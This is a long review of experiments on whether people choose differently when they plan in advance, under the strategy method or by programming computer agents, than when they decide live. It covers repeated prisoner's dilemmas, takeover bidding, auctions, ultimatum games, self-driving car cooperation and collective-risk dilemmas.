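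Dal Bó and Frechette, in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, asked participants to design a strategy that would play a whole repeated game for them. They found that asking for strategies had negligible effects on behaviour. Many participants chose simple rules, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Another was the grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A rule based only on the previous round can be specified with five answers, one for the opening move and one for each way the previous round could have ended. This may be why participants could write down in advance the choices they would have made round by round.

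People can cooperate at similar rates under a written rule and in live play even if the written rule differs from the one they follow in live play. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish between asking people for their strategies and inferring strategies from their choices. Inference is difficult when both players cooperate in every round, because someone who uses tit-for-tat then makes the same choices as someone who uses the grim trigger or always cooperates. These rules lead to different choices only after somebody defects.

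People may also follow mixed strategies, which leave some choices to chance. Suppose a player forgives a single defection 70 percent of the time. If the form lets her write only "cooperate" or "defect", she will probably write "cooperate", and her live choices will differ from her written answer 30 percent of the time even though she hasn't changed her mind.

### Less kindness in advance, when there is a difference

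Most of these experiments found that the method made little difference to kindness. Where it did matter, people were usually kinder when they decided in the moment. Brandts and Charness's survey identified six studies of reward or cooperation, and only Casari and Cason's showed a significant difference. In Brandts and Charness's own game about lying, 23.1 percent of receivers rewarded good treatment under direct response and 17.1 percent under the strategy method, a gap that could easily be chance. The other four studies found no difference. People were also kinder in the moment in Chen and Schonger's trust game and in the stopping game by Murphy and his colleagues. The main exception is Kübler and Müller's price-setting game.

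Casari and Cason's responders were less generous when they decided in advance. The cost of generosity can't explain this pattern, because generosity costs less on average when people plan it, which should make them more generous.

People might instead respond less strongly to good or bad treatment when they only imagine it. That would explain why they returned less in some trust games and punished less in several punishment experiments. They might also be more careful with their money when they decide in advance, which would have the same effects because returning money and punishing both cost money. Neither explanation fits Chen and Schonger's ultimatum games, in which people refused unfair offers more often when they decided in advance, even though refusing meant giving up money.

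Advance answers identify broad types of people more reliably than they predict exact amounts. Free riders and conditional cooperators tend to behave as their answers suggest, but in Columbus and Böhm's experiment the correlation between predicted and actual transfers was only 0.47, so the predictions accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in transfers.

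## When listing every case prevents mistakes and when it causes them

A plan can differ from a later choice even when a person's wishes and feelings stay the same, because people misread payoffs, overlook cases and calculate badly. The strategy method might prevent such mistakes by showing every case together on one form, or cause them by making people reason about things that haven't happened. Experimenters have found evidence of both.

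### Fewer odd choices in the largest experiment

The best evidence that planning prevents mistakes comes from *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, the 2026 experiment with more than 8,000 participants. Marcus Roel and Zhuoqiong Chen (not the Chen of Chen and Schonger) registered the design in 2019. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game in which the proposer could make only an equal or an unequal offer. Each person kept the same role in both games but had a new partner in the second. Some second players decided in advance, and others after seeing the first player's move.

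The researchers also told some participants about earlier experiments in which most first players had been selfish, and others about experiments in which most had not. The registered plan for *Strategy vs. direct-response method* describes two ways these expectations could distort advance answers. A second player who can't keep the cases separate might let her expectation of defection affect her answer to cooperation, so she would reward cooperation less often. A selfish player who wants to look good would promise to reward cooperation more often when she expects defection, because she probably won't have to keep the promise.

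The method made no apparent difference to how often second players rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. This is evidence against a general tendency to refuse more often when deciding in advance, which Chen and Schonger had found in a much smaller online experiment. The two distortions are still possible, because opposite effects in the two information groups could cancel out in the average.

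The method did affect two choices that are harder to understand. People who decided in advance were less likely to cooperate with someone who had defected, and less likely to reject a fair offer. The researchers interpret this as people making fewer mistakes.

### Whether these choices are mistakes

Rejecting an equal split leaves both players with nothing, so players who are greedy, kind or averse to inequality should all accept it. Rejecting it is probably a mistake in most cases. Cooperating with a defector is less clearly a mistake, because a very generous person might do it on purpose. But such a person should do it whether they decide in advance or in the moment, so generosity alone can't explain why people did it less often when deciding in advance.

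A more serious alternative is that the form changes what people think they ought to do. Someone who sees "if the other player cooperates" next to "if the other player defects" may feel that they should answer the two differently. Similarly, Columbus and Böhm found that a table of possible transfers made matching the other player seem more appropriate. But if this were the main cause, people who decided in advance should also have rewarded cooperation and rejected unfair offers more often, and they didn't.

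It may seem strange that people could make fewer mistakes without changing how often they reward cooperation. But mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a share *w* of people want to cooperate, and a share *m* of everyone chooses the opposite of what they want, the share who cooperate is

w × (1 − m) + (1 − w) × m = w + m × (1 − 2w).

Suppose 10 percent of people make this mistake. If nobody wants to cooperate with a defector, 10 percent will do so anyway. If half want to reward cooperation, 5 percent of all players will fail to reward it by mistake and another 5 percent will reward it by mistake, so the share who reward it stays at 50 percent. Mistakes are therefore easiest to see when nearly everyone wants the same thing. The results fit this explanation if people were fairly evenly divided about rewarding cooperation and rejecting unfair offers.

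Random clicking alone can't explain the mistakes, because people who click at random would do so under both methods. The form must have helped people understand or pay attention, perhaps by showing them that there were two different cases. The researchers asked people questions about the instructions, so a direct test could check whether the odd choices came mainly from those who had misunderstood. This would be useful because the researchers' registered predictions were about expectations, not mistakes.

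The result also goes against one explanation for the centipede experiments, that people plan carelessly for unlikely cases because mistakes there cost little on average. In these two simple games, any carelessness seems to have mattered less than the benefit of seeing both cases.

A list can also help people answer consistently, which may be why the listed bids in Rapoport and Fuller's trading experiment followed the items' values more consistently than the live bids did. Someone who writes 40 next to an item worth 50 and 35 next to an item worth 60 can see that she has bid less for the more valuable item. In live trading she sees one value per round and may have forgotten her earlier bid. Still, consistent bids can all be too high, and the participants had practised before they wrote their lists.

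### One bid for two possible firms

Planning is harder when a single answer has to work in several cases. Suppose a buyer wants to take over a firm that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner. In either case, it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows which value is correct and accepts any bid at or above it, but the buyer must bid without knowing.

| Bid | Result if the firm is worth 20 | Result if the firm is worth 120 | Average |
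|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | No sale, 0 | 5 |
| 70 | 30 − 70 = −40 | No sale, 0 | −20 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −15 |

The best bid for anyone who doesn't enjoy large risks is 20. A bid of 70 might seem sensible because it is the firm's average value, but the owner will accept it only if the firm is worth 20.

A shop owner could make the same mistake by telling an AI agent to pay 60 dollars for any used phone, because used phones are worth about 60 dollars on average. Customers with good phones would keep them, and the agent would buy the bad ones.

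Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested why people find this hard. Some participants faced one firm with two possible values, as in the example. Others faced two firms, one known to be worth 20 and the other 120, and made a single bid that went to both. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the one-firm version, so that a bid of 20 earned 10 and a bid of 120 lost 30 in both versions, on average with one firm and exactly with two. Both versions required the same calculations, but only the one-firm version involved uncertainty.

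Participants made 20 bids of this kind and then 5 in which the two values were close together. If the values are 50 and 54, for example, the buyer should bid 54, since the buyer then always gets the firm and makes a profit. The experimenters counted people as successful if they made the best bid in each of the last 10 rounds. Of the 188 people facing an uncertain firm, 19.7 percent succeeded, compared with 41.5 percent of the 183 people facing two certain firms.

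A third group bid for one firm whose value they knew, so they only had to bid that value. Only 62.6 percent did so in all of the last 10 rounds. Going from one known value to two possible values lowered the success rate by 42.9 points. About half of that drop came from uncertainty, and the rest came from having to consider two values instead of one.

People who like risk might have bid 120 on purpose. To check this, the experimenters offered participants the same gambles without the story about firms, and about 69 percent never chose the risky one. Accounting for these choices barely changed the gap between the groups. The gap was also large in the five rounds where the high bid was best regardless of risk preference. In those rounds, 47.9 percent of participants always bid high under uncertainty, compared with 65 percent with two certain firms.

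The participants' written advice helps explain the difference. Each person advised a future participant on what to bid for firms worth 20 and 120, and earned that participant's profit if the participant chose the advice as the most helpful. Either bid can be paired with either value, so there are four outcomes to consider. With two certain firms, 52.5 percent of advisers mentioned all four, compared with 26.6 percent under uncertainty. Advisers who mentioned all four were far more likely to have bid well. People seem to check what happens to each firm more carefully when both firms exist.

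Receiving advice helped much more when nothing was uncertain. Of the people who read five pieces of advice about two certain firms, 72.5 percent succeeded, compared with 24.4 percent of those who read advice about one uncertain firm. The comparison is rough because each group had about 40 people and their advice came from different writers. However, nearly everyone in both groups had read at least one piece of advice that mentioned all four outcomes.

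Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found a smaller effect of certainty in a different task. People guessed the colour of a box, knowing, for instance, that six of ten boxes were green and four were red. The best strategy is always to guess green, but many people guess green only 60 percent of the time. About 10 percentage points more people used the best strategy when their guess applied to all ten boxes than when it applied to one box drawn at random. If this carries over to policies, a shop owner might write better rules by picturing 100 customers who will all turn up than by picturing one uncertain customer.

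### Learning from something that hasn't happened

The takeover task is difficult because the buyer must choose one bid, whether the firm is worth 20 or 120. A strategy-method form would instead have a row for each value, and she could write a different bid in each. To choose a single bid well, she has to ask what she could infer about the firm's value if the owner accepted.

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, studied this kind of inference with a voting game. A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten, some red and some blue. The participant votes on its colour without seeing it, alongside two computer voters that can see it. She earns 2 dollars if the majority vote is right. She knows that both computer voters vote red if the ball is red, and that if it is blue, each votes blue with a certain probability and otherwise votes red.

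Suppose nine of the ten balls are red. The participant should vote blue, even though red looks like the obvious choice. Her vote matters only if the two computer voters disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. If the ball is red, they have already settled the result, so the number of red balls in the jar shouldn't change her vote.

When people had to vote before seeing the computers' votes, 79 percent failed to vote this way, even after many rounds. With detailed feedback after each round, 50 percent still failed. When a new group saw the computers' votes first, only 22 percent failed. They could see that the computers had disagreed and work out what this meant.

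Esponda and Vespa then asked the people who had succeeded to vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79 percent of them failed. They had already shown that they could draw the right conclusion from a split vote, but they failed to imagine the split vote and draw that conclusion beforehand. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), likewise reports an overall failure rate between 50 and 80 percent, depending on feedback. According to Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, about 76 percent of the participants in that study consistently decided correctly when they knew the case, and about 22 percent did so afterwards when they didn't know it.

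*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) separates two parts of this kind of thinking: imagining a piece of information before it arrives, and comparing several pieces that might arrive. A later version reports that people treat imagined information as less informative than information they have received, and that comparison becomes harder when the possible pieces of information are not symmetric. A planner could have this trouble with a medical test, for example, if a positive result is strong evidence of illness but a negative result is only weak evidence against it.

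### Bidding on a clock or in a sealed envelope

Auctions offer a closer comparison between planning and deciding in the moment. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values the prize at 10 dollars should bid 10 in the sealed auction and stay in the clock auction until the price reaches 10. Her sealed bid is in effect a plan for the clock auction that states only when to stop, much like the reduced plans in centipede games.

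Li (2017) argues in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that the clock makes the right choice easier to recognise. If a bidder values the prize at 10 dollars and the price is 8, leaving gives her nothing, while staying until 10 can't lose her money. She can see this without thinking about the other bidders. With sealed bids, a bid of 11 can look better than a bid of 10, because 11 might win the prize for 8 while 10 might win nothing. To see that it isn't better, she has to compare the two bids against the same highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 8, she wins and pays 8 with either bid. If it is 10.50, the bid of 11 wins but loses her 50 cents.

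Li tested this with 144 students at Ohio State University in groups of four. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid correctly. Over the first five rounds, the average error was 8.04 dollars with sealed bids and 3.19 dollars with the clock. Over the next five, the errors were 4.99 and 1.77 dollars. These were large mistakes, since correct bidding would have given the winner an expected profit of only about 4 dollars. The clock also did better in an unfamiliar version of the auction with an extra random charge, so past experience with clock auctions is less likely to explain its advantage.

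But Li's clock auction also showed bidders how many rivals remained, which sealed bidders couldn't see. In a later experiment in Berlin, some people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price clock that dropped them out automatically. From the fourth round on, seeing the clock alone accounted for about half of the clock auction's advantage. Bidding live made little further difference unless people could also see their rivals leave. Live bidders made smaller errors in the first round, though, so deciding in the moment seems to help beginners most.

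In another of Li's games, four players received prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. In some groups, players took turns picking from the prizes that remained. In others, each player ranked all four prizes in advance, and the experimenter then gave each player in turn the highest-ranked prize that remained. The best ranking was always by value, but 36 percent of the games with advance rankings ended with the wrong allocation, compared with 7 percent when people picked on their turn. The rates were 40 and 8 percent when Li had other students play once for prizes of up to $15.

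### When side-by-side comparison helps

These results suggest that comparing cases side by side helps when each case is easy to value, as in the small prisoner's dilemma and ultimatum games. Planning leads to mistakes when the right answer depends on what a case would reveal, as in the takeover and voting tasks. People can often interpret an event correctly once it happens but don't take it into account beforehand.

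Li's prize game doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Anyone can see that 1.25 dollars is better than 1 dollar, and nobody has to infer anything from the other players' choices. But the ranking form doesn't list the cases. A full strategy-method form would list all 11 sets of prizes that a player might have to choose from (all four prizes, four sets of three and six sets of two). Few people would choose wrongly in a row that offered 1.25 dollars or 1 dollar. With a single ranking, they have to work out for themselves that the honest order is best in every case. The most common mistake was to swap the top two prizes, perhaps because people thought they had little chance of getting the best one.

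So some of the harm may come from forms that leave people to find the important cases. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested a format that directs people to the cases in which their choice matters. Much of the odd behaviour they studied, including overbidding in auctions, appeared in the usual format but not in this one. In the voting game, such a form might ask, "If the two computers disagree, how do you vote?" The voter would still have to infer that the ball is blue, but she would no longer have to find the case that matters.

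### How the number of cases matters

The takeover task quickly gets harder as cases are added. The only sensible bids are the firm's possible values, so with *n* values there are *n* bids to compare and *n* × *n* outcomes to consider. Two values produce 4 outcomes, and ten produce 100. In a wage-setting task with 113 students at Ohio State University, 26.5 percent answered all nine questions correctly when they had one job to fill, and only 3.5 percent did when they had two. The students with two jobs also had to choose two wages, so the number of cases wasn't the only difference.

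The survey by Brandts and Charness seems to show the opposite, since its four clear differences between the methods all came from designs with at most two cases. Only 13 of the 29 comparisons had so few cases, and four comparisons picked at random would all come from those 13 about 3 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one, because Brandts and Charness looked at several features of the experiments, and one of them could easily show a pattern by accident.

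The two findings are compatible because a long form can be easy to fill in. A responder with 11 possible offers may only need to decide the lowest one she will accept, and the other answers follow. Someone can fill in all 21 rows of a public goods table with the rule "give what the others give". In the wage-setting task, however, each additional case changed the calculation. The number of separate judgements a planner must make is therefore probably a better guide to difficulty than the number of rows.

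A person with only two rows to fill in can judge each case separately, so any change in her feelings between planning and acting can directly affect her answer. If she has 21 rows, she may instead follow a simple rule that depends less on how she feels at the time. Nobody has established that this explains the survey's pattern.

### Playing before planning

Selten's remedy for poor planning was to have people play the game before writing a strategy. The voting experiment shows that live play is not always enough. Most people who had learned to vote correctly after seeing the other votes still failed when they had to vote first. They had practised interpreting a split vote but not anticipating one.

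Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that simpler practice helped a little. People who bid for one firm of known value for 25 rounds before facing an uncertain firm had a success rate of 27.8 percent, compared with 19.7 percent among people without this practice. Even among those who had mastered the simple task, only 41.7 percent succeeded with an uncertain firm.

Practice at planning, with feedback on how the plan turned out, looks more useful. Li's sealed bidders reduced their average error by more than a third between the first and last five rounds. The share of his ranking games that ended with the wrong allocation fell from 43.3 to 28.9 percent. That drop could be chance, and the share was still far above the 6.7 percent for people who picked on their turn. The bidders in Berlin who watched a clock carry out their sealed bids also soon did better than those who saw only the results.

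People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback when luck affects the outcome. A buyer who bids 120 for the uncertain firm loses 15 on average, but half the time she gains 60 and may conclude that her plan was good. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, partly because earlier research had shown that experience doesn't stop people from bidding too high in this task. Selten's students had a better chance to learn because they saw how their programs did over a whole tournament before revising them.

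## What changes when people program an agent instead of acting themselves

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter applied each participant's written answers. Other researchers have told participants that a computer agent will act for them, and asked them to program it. Participants rarely write code for this. They usually fill in a form to specify what the agent should do, much as they would under the strategy method. They are therefore closer to the position of a principal who writes a policy for an AI agent.

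### Refusing unfair offers through an agent

For *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the ultimatum game and a variant called the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps his share, so refusing does not punish the proposer. Players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. They thought they were playing with other participants or with agents representing them, but a script made the other side's decisions.

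In one experiment, a script always offered responders 2 or 3 of 20 tickets. Some of the 198 responders saw the offer and then answered it. Others programmed an agent beforehand by filling in a form on whether it should accept each possible offer. Averaged over two games, 62 percent accepted the unfair offer when they answered themselves, compared with 39 percent when they programmed an agent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 300 new people and added a group that used the strategy method. This group filled in a similar form whose instructions didn't mention an agent. Acceptance was 60 percent under direct response, 46 percent under the strategy method and 45 percent through an agent. In a shorter version of the paper, de Melo and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent made a difference only because people had to decide ahead of time.

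That reading is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the agent itself. Judging by the standard errors, acting through an agent could have raised or lowered acceptance by about 10 percentage points without the researchers detecting it.

Because the offers were scripted, everyone faced the same low offers, so a different mix of offers can't explain the gap between early and late decisions, as it might in some of the earlier ultimatum experiments. The result agrees with Chen and Schonger's online experiment, where people also refused more often in advance and the gap was largest for low offers. It disagrees with the experiment with more than 8,000 participants, where the method made no apparent difference to how often people rejected unfair offers. The forms may partly explain this disagreement, since the larger experiment had only an equal and an unequal offer,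 while de Melo's responders saw every offer from 0 to 20, which may have made 2 tickets look especially small.

### Why programming might make people fairer

De Melo and colleagues think that people who program an agent have to consider every situation it might face, so they look for one rule that fits them all and rely on social norms such as fairness. This could explain the responders' behaviour, but it doesn't easily explain the results for 197 other people who played as proposers. They offered 7.2 tickets on average through an agent and 6.4 when they played directly (p = 0.043). Programming an agent to make an offer only meant choosing one number, so the proposers didn't need a rule to cover many situations. If the difference is real, something else about the task must have made them more generous.

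The researchers doubt that participants wanted to protect their reputations, because everyone was anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. But a responder can care about her self-image even without an audience. Chen and Schonger argued that she may enjoy thinking of herself as someone who refuses unfair offers. That would also explain why anyone refuses in the impunity game, where a responder who refuses loses the tickets without affecting the proposer.

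Programming an agent also made the responders feel more distant from the other player. They averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale of psychological distance, compared with 2.7 for people who played directly. Other experiments suggest that people treat distant strangers less fairly, so if distance had this effect here, something else outweighed it. Proposers were less generous to agents, offering 7.3 tickets to a person but 6.3 to an agent that represented a person. A principal who uses an agent may therefore treat others more fairly but be treated worse by them.

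In a final experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of mobile phones to a scripted buyer. A deal could be worth up to 760 points to the seller, but the buyer's offers rose only from 30 points to 140 over six rounds. Some people programmed an agent by accepting or countering three example offers for each round. Of these, 23 percent reached an agreement, compared with 44 percent of people who negotiated for themselves. Those who programmed an agent also made higher last demands, averaging 484 points compared with 307.

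De Melo and colleagues interpret this as another sign of concern for fairness, since the buyer was being unfair. But nobody faced a fair buyer, so it could equally be ordinary toughness. The example offers may also have contributed. Two of the three in each round were better than the buyer's actual offers, so people who programmed an agent had reason to hope for more. Live negotiators could see that the buyer was barely conceding, and about a quarter of those who might otherwise have held out seem to have settled.

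Earlier experiments in which people programmed agents had mixed results. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Grosz and her colleagues, who found that people were more demanding through an agent in a trading game, and by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, who found that programmed decisions were closer to what game theory recommends. Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld ran a game of trust and revenge in which people trusted about as much through an agent as when they acted themselves, and took slightly more revenge.

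### Cars that cooperate

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch next studied cooperation in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Gratch said they had expected people to become more selfish when acting through a machine (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). Instead, people cooperated more across five experiments with 1,225 volunteers.

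*Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, published in Pacific Standard, describes the opening experiment. Ninety-six Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each imagined being in a stopped car and chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would be more comfortable but worse for the environment. The situation came up 10 times. Half the participants decided in the moment, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance. Those who programmed a car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, whether they had described themselves as selfish or selfless.

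The researchers' explanation is that an immediate selfish reward stands out less when people program a machine, so they give more weight to everyone's interests. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, recounts how the other experiments tested and extended this idea:

- Another experiment supported the explanation by showing that short-term rewards became less prominent when people programmed their cars, and that this increased cooperation.
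- People still cooperated more through their cars when they could reprogram them during the game.
- People adjusted their programs according to how the other players had behaved.
- The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game with no cars.

In the experiment with reprogramming, the effect appeared even though people could change their early decisions. But this doesn't show that they would have made the same choices from scratch. If the immediate reward becomes more tempting once the game starts, people who can reprogram their cars should go back to making more selfish choices. Perhaps some did, while others left a cooperative program alone because changing it took effort or felt inconsistent.

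*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, which reports a later experiment with Chinese participants, gives some support to this possibility. People again cooperated more when they programmed a car in advance. When the car came with automatic decisions that participants could change, a more cooperative starting program led to more cooperation in the end.

Experience with an agent can also change what people want from one before they write any instructions. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent could change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics people endorsed.

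### The collective-risk game

The car experiments ask whether people are willing to cooperate. In a collective-risk game, willing people can still fail, because the group has to reach an exact target. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used this version:

1. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money.
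2. In each of 10 rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account.
3. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left.
4. If it holds less, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose what they have left.

If everyone gives 2 units per round, the group reaches 6 × 2 × 10 = 120, and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group does better by reaching the target, but each player would like the others to make the contributions.

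In one version, participants chose one of five ready-made agents, which the experimenters labelled only with letters. Three each gave a fixed amount every round. One gave when the others had given enough in the previous round, and one gave when they hadn't. In another version, participants customised an agent by setting its opening contribution, a threshold for the others' total contributions, and what to give when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started.

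| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 8 of 12 (67 percent) |
| Ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87 percent) |
| Customised agents | 7 of 8 (88 percent) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69 percent) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that the agents helped by acting as commitment devices. A person who plays live may stop giving when others give little, because she feels betrayed or wants to avoid being exploited. Someone who has chosen an agent can't respond that way. People also seem to have chosen agents with the group in mind. More people chose the agent that always gave 4, and fewer chose the one that never gave, than the researchers expected from a model based on live play.

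The evidence that agents helped is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Even if we combine the two kinds of agent, a gap as large as the one between 20 of 23 groups with agents and 8 of 12 without would arise by chance about 20 percent of the time. Also, the people who played for themselves had taken part in an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to play live or use an agent.

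Earnings were more unequal within the groups that used agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. More people were willing to use an agent again if they had customised it. Participants in the mixed groups tended to underestimate the agents. In the groups that failed, 80 percent of the human players thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

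### Generous programs that miss the target

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025) reports a larger experiment that led to a less favourable conclusion. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues recruited 460 people online and put them into 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, and each group had to collect 80 coins in 10 rounds. If a group failed, its players had a 50 percent chance of losing everything they had left.

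This lower risk gives players less reason to avoid failure. If they share the cost equally and succeed, each keeps 20 coins. If nobody contributes, each has a 50% chance of keeping 40 coins, which is also worth 20 on average, so a group might fail on purpose.

Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per player in each round, and others could give any whole number from 0 to 4. People who delegated filled in a form with four parts:

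- what the agent should give in the opening round
- what it should give in later rounds, depending on the others' average contribution in the previous round
- how many coins the account should hold before the agent changes its strategy
- what it should give after that, again depending on the others' previous contributions

The form needed 8 answers when players had three options and 12 when they had five.

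With three options, delegating groups contributed significantly more than groups that played for themselves. They collected 91.8 coins on average, almost 12 more than they needed, but were no more likely to reach the target because their totals varied so much. With five options, delegating groups contributed about as much as groups that played for themselves, but only about half reached the target, compared with 91 percent of the others.

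Small errors can make a group miss its target. Suppose all four agents copy the others' average from the previous round, rounded to the nearest whole coin. Three agents open with 2 coins and one opens with 1, so the account receives 7 coins in the first round. In each of the remaining nine rounds, the average rounds to 2 for every agent, so they all give 2 and the account receives 8. The total is 7 + 9 × 8 = 79, one coin short of the 80 needed. All four players now face an even chance of losing everything, even though they were willing to cooperate and their programs were almost right.

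People playing live would see 71 coins in the account after nine rounds and know they needed 9 more. One of them could give 3 coins instead of 2. The agents couldn't do this, because the form didn't allow an instruction such as "in the last round, pay whatever is missing".

The form allowed people to leave a safety margin. A principal could tell the agent to give 3 coins in every round until the account reached 80, then stop. If all four did so, the account would hold 84 coins after seven rounds and each would have paid 21, only one more than an equal share. But someone who used this program while the others gave 2 would pay 27 coins by the time the group reached the target, while the others paid 18 each. Someone who chose a cautious program over a precise one that saved money would therefore have had to trust the others to do the same or be willing to pay more than they did.

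### What people changed before the next game

After the game, Terrucha and colleagues surprised the participants with another game. People stayed in the same groups, and those who had delegated could reprogram their agents after seeing the results and the programs the others had used.

They generally corrected their earlier errors. People whose groups had failed contributed more, and those whose groups had succeeded contributed less. With three options, the average total fell from 91.8 coins to 79.9, almost exactly the target of 80. But many groups can fail even when the average is on target. If half the groups collect 70 coins and half collect 90, the average is 80, and half of them fail. With five options, delegating groups were still significantly less likely to succeed than groups that played for themselves.

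Groups that played for themselves responded differently to failure. Those that failed contributed less in the next game than those that succeeded, and were more likely to fail again. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that these players felt betrayed, while people who delegated stayed focused on the target. But only seven groups that played for themselves failed the opening game, which is a small sample for this comparison. People who delegated could also see from the programs that someone who gave little might have intended to give more if others did, while people who played for themselves could see only what each person had done.

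The results of the 2022 and 2025 experiments may differ because live players needed more help in 2022. Groups then had six members, and each player could give only 0, 2 or 4 per round. Someone who wanted to give slightly less than a fair share had to give nothing, which could look like a refusal to cooperate. In 2025, live players in groups of four succeeded 91 percent of the time when they had five options. Betrayal was rare, so agents had little of it to prevent, and they couldn't fix the many small shortfalls. This doesn't explain everything, because delegation didn't raise the success rate in the three-option version of the 2025 experiment either. That experiment also ran online and had a lower risk, and either difference could have changed how people played.

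### When a wrong delegate beats live mistakes

Some of the same researchers built a theoretical model in which delegation usually helps. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) summarises the model's main assumptions. People who play for themselves may make an error in any round. People who delegate may choose or program the wrong strategy, but the agent then carries it out perfectly. Across a wide range of error rates, groups that delegate are more likely to avoid the collective loss.

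A simple calculation, separate from the model, shows why the number of decisions matters. Suppose four people need to contribute in all 10 rounds, and any error means giving too little and ruins the group's chances. If each decision has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that all four choose the right delegates is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. People playing live make 40 decisions, so their chance of avoiding every error is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent.

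This calculation assumes that live players never notice and repair an error. In the 2025 experiment, live players could see the account and adjust, and nearly all their groups succeeded when they had five options. An error in a program also lasts longer. A person who gives 1 coin instead of 2 by mistake sets the group back one coin, while an agent with the same mistake in its program may repeat it for 10 rounds. Delegation should therefore help most when live errors are common and hard to undo, and least when people can easily see how far they are from the goal.

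In the model, groups that succeed more often don't always contribute more in total, so delegation shouldn't be judged by success alone. When the simulated populations could choose, they were more likely to settle on ready-made agents than on agents they had to program themselves.

### More giving but less cooperation

Terrucha has since worked with Nils Köbis on a broader set of experiments, designed for 3,200 participants and described by their research centre (RC Trust, 2026). Participants play for themselves, must delegate to an agent, or choose whether to delegate. Depending on the kind of agent, they control it by writing rules, setting goals, selecting training data or prompting a language model.

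The experiments cover four games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. The prisoner's dilemma works as before. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. The snowdrift game is the same as Chicken. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck.

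In the first results, people were more generous in the dictator game when they delegated, but they cooperated less in the other three games. The drop in cooperation conflicts with the car experiments, where people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they programmed a machine.

In the dictator game, the other player has no decision to make, so a generous person doesn't need to worry about being exploited. In the other games, a person may cooperate less if she expects agents to be selfish, as many people in the mixed collective-risk groups seem to have done. Suppose a stag hunt pays 4 to each player if both cooperate, 0 to someone who cooperates alone and 3 to anyone who plays safe. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other player cooperates is above 3 in 4. If delegation lowers a player's estimate of that chance from 80 to 70 percent, she should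 switch to the safe choice even if she is no more selfish than before.

Pessimism can't easily explain the result in the snowdrift game, though. A driver who expects the other to stay in the car has more reason to start shovelling, so pessimism should increase cooperation. People may be trying to commit themselves by programming the agent to stay in the car, so that the other side has to do the work. That would help only if the other player knew about the program before choosing.

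According to RC Trust, participants who had earned more through an agent tended to use one again, while those who had done better on their own tended not to. People who choose to use an agent may therefore come to differ from people who are told to use one. If selfish players find that agents earn them more and generous players don't, comparing people who delegate with people who don't will partly measure who chose to delegate, not just the effect of delegating. These games measure generosity and cooperation rather than honesty, which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examine in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

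### Deciding early, using an agent and being bound

Programming an agent usually changes three things at once. The principal decides early, acts through something else, and can't change her mind once the interaction starts. The experiments combine these in different ways:

| Situation | Decides early | Acts through an agent | Can't change the plan during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | No | No | No plan |
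| Strategy method | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents in the ultimatum and collective-risk games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars that people could reprogram | Yes | Yes | No |

Deciding early seems to explain most of the extra refusals in the ultimatum game, because people refused about as often under the strategy method as through an agent. Both groups were also bound by their answers, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of deciding early. But being bound probably had little influence. In the earlier experiments where people could revise their plans, most didn't, and people with reprogrammable cars still cooperated more than people who drove themselves.

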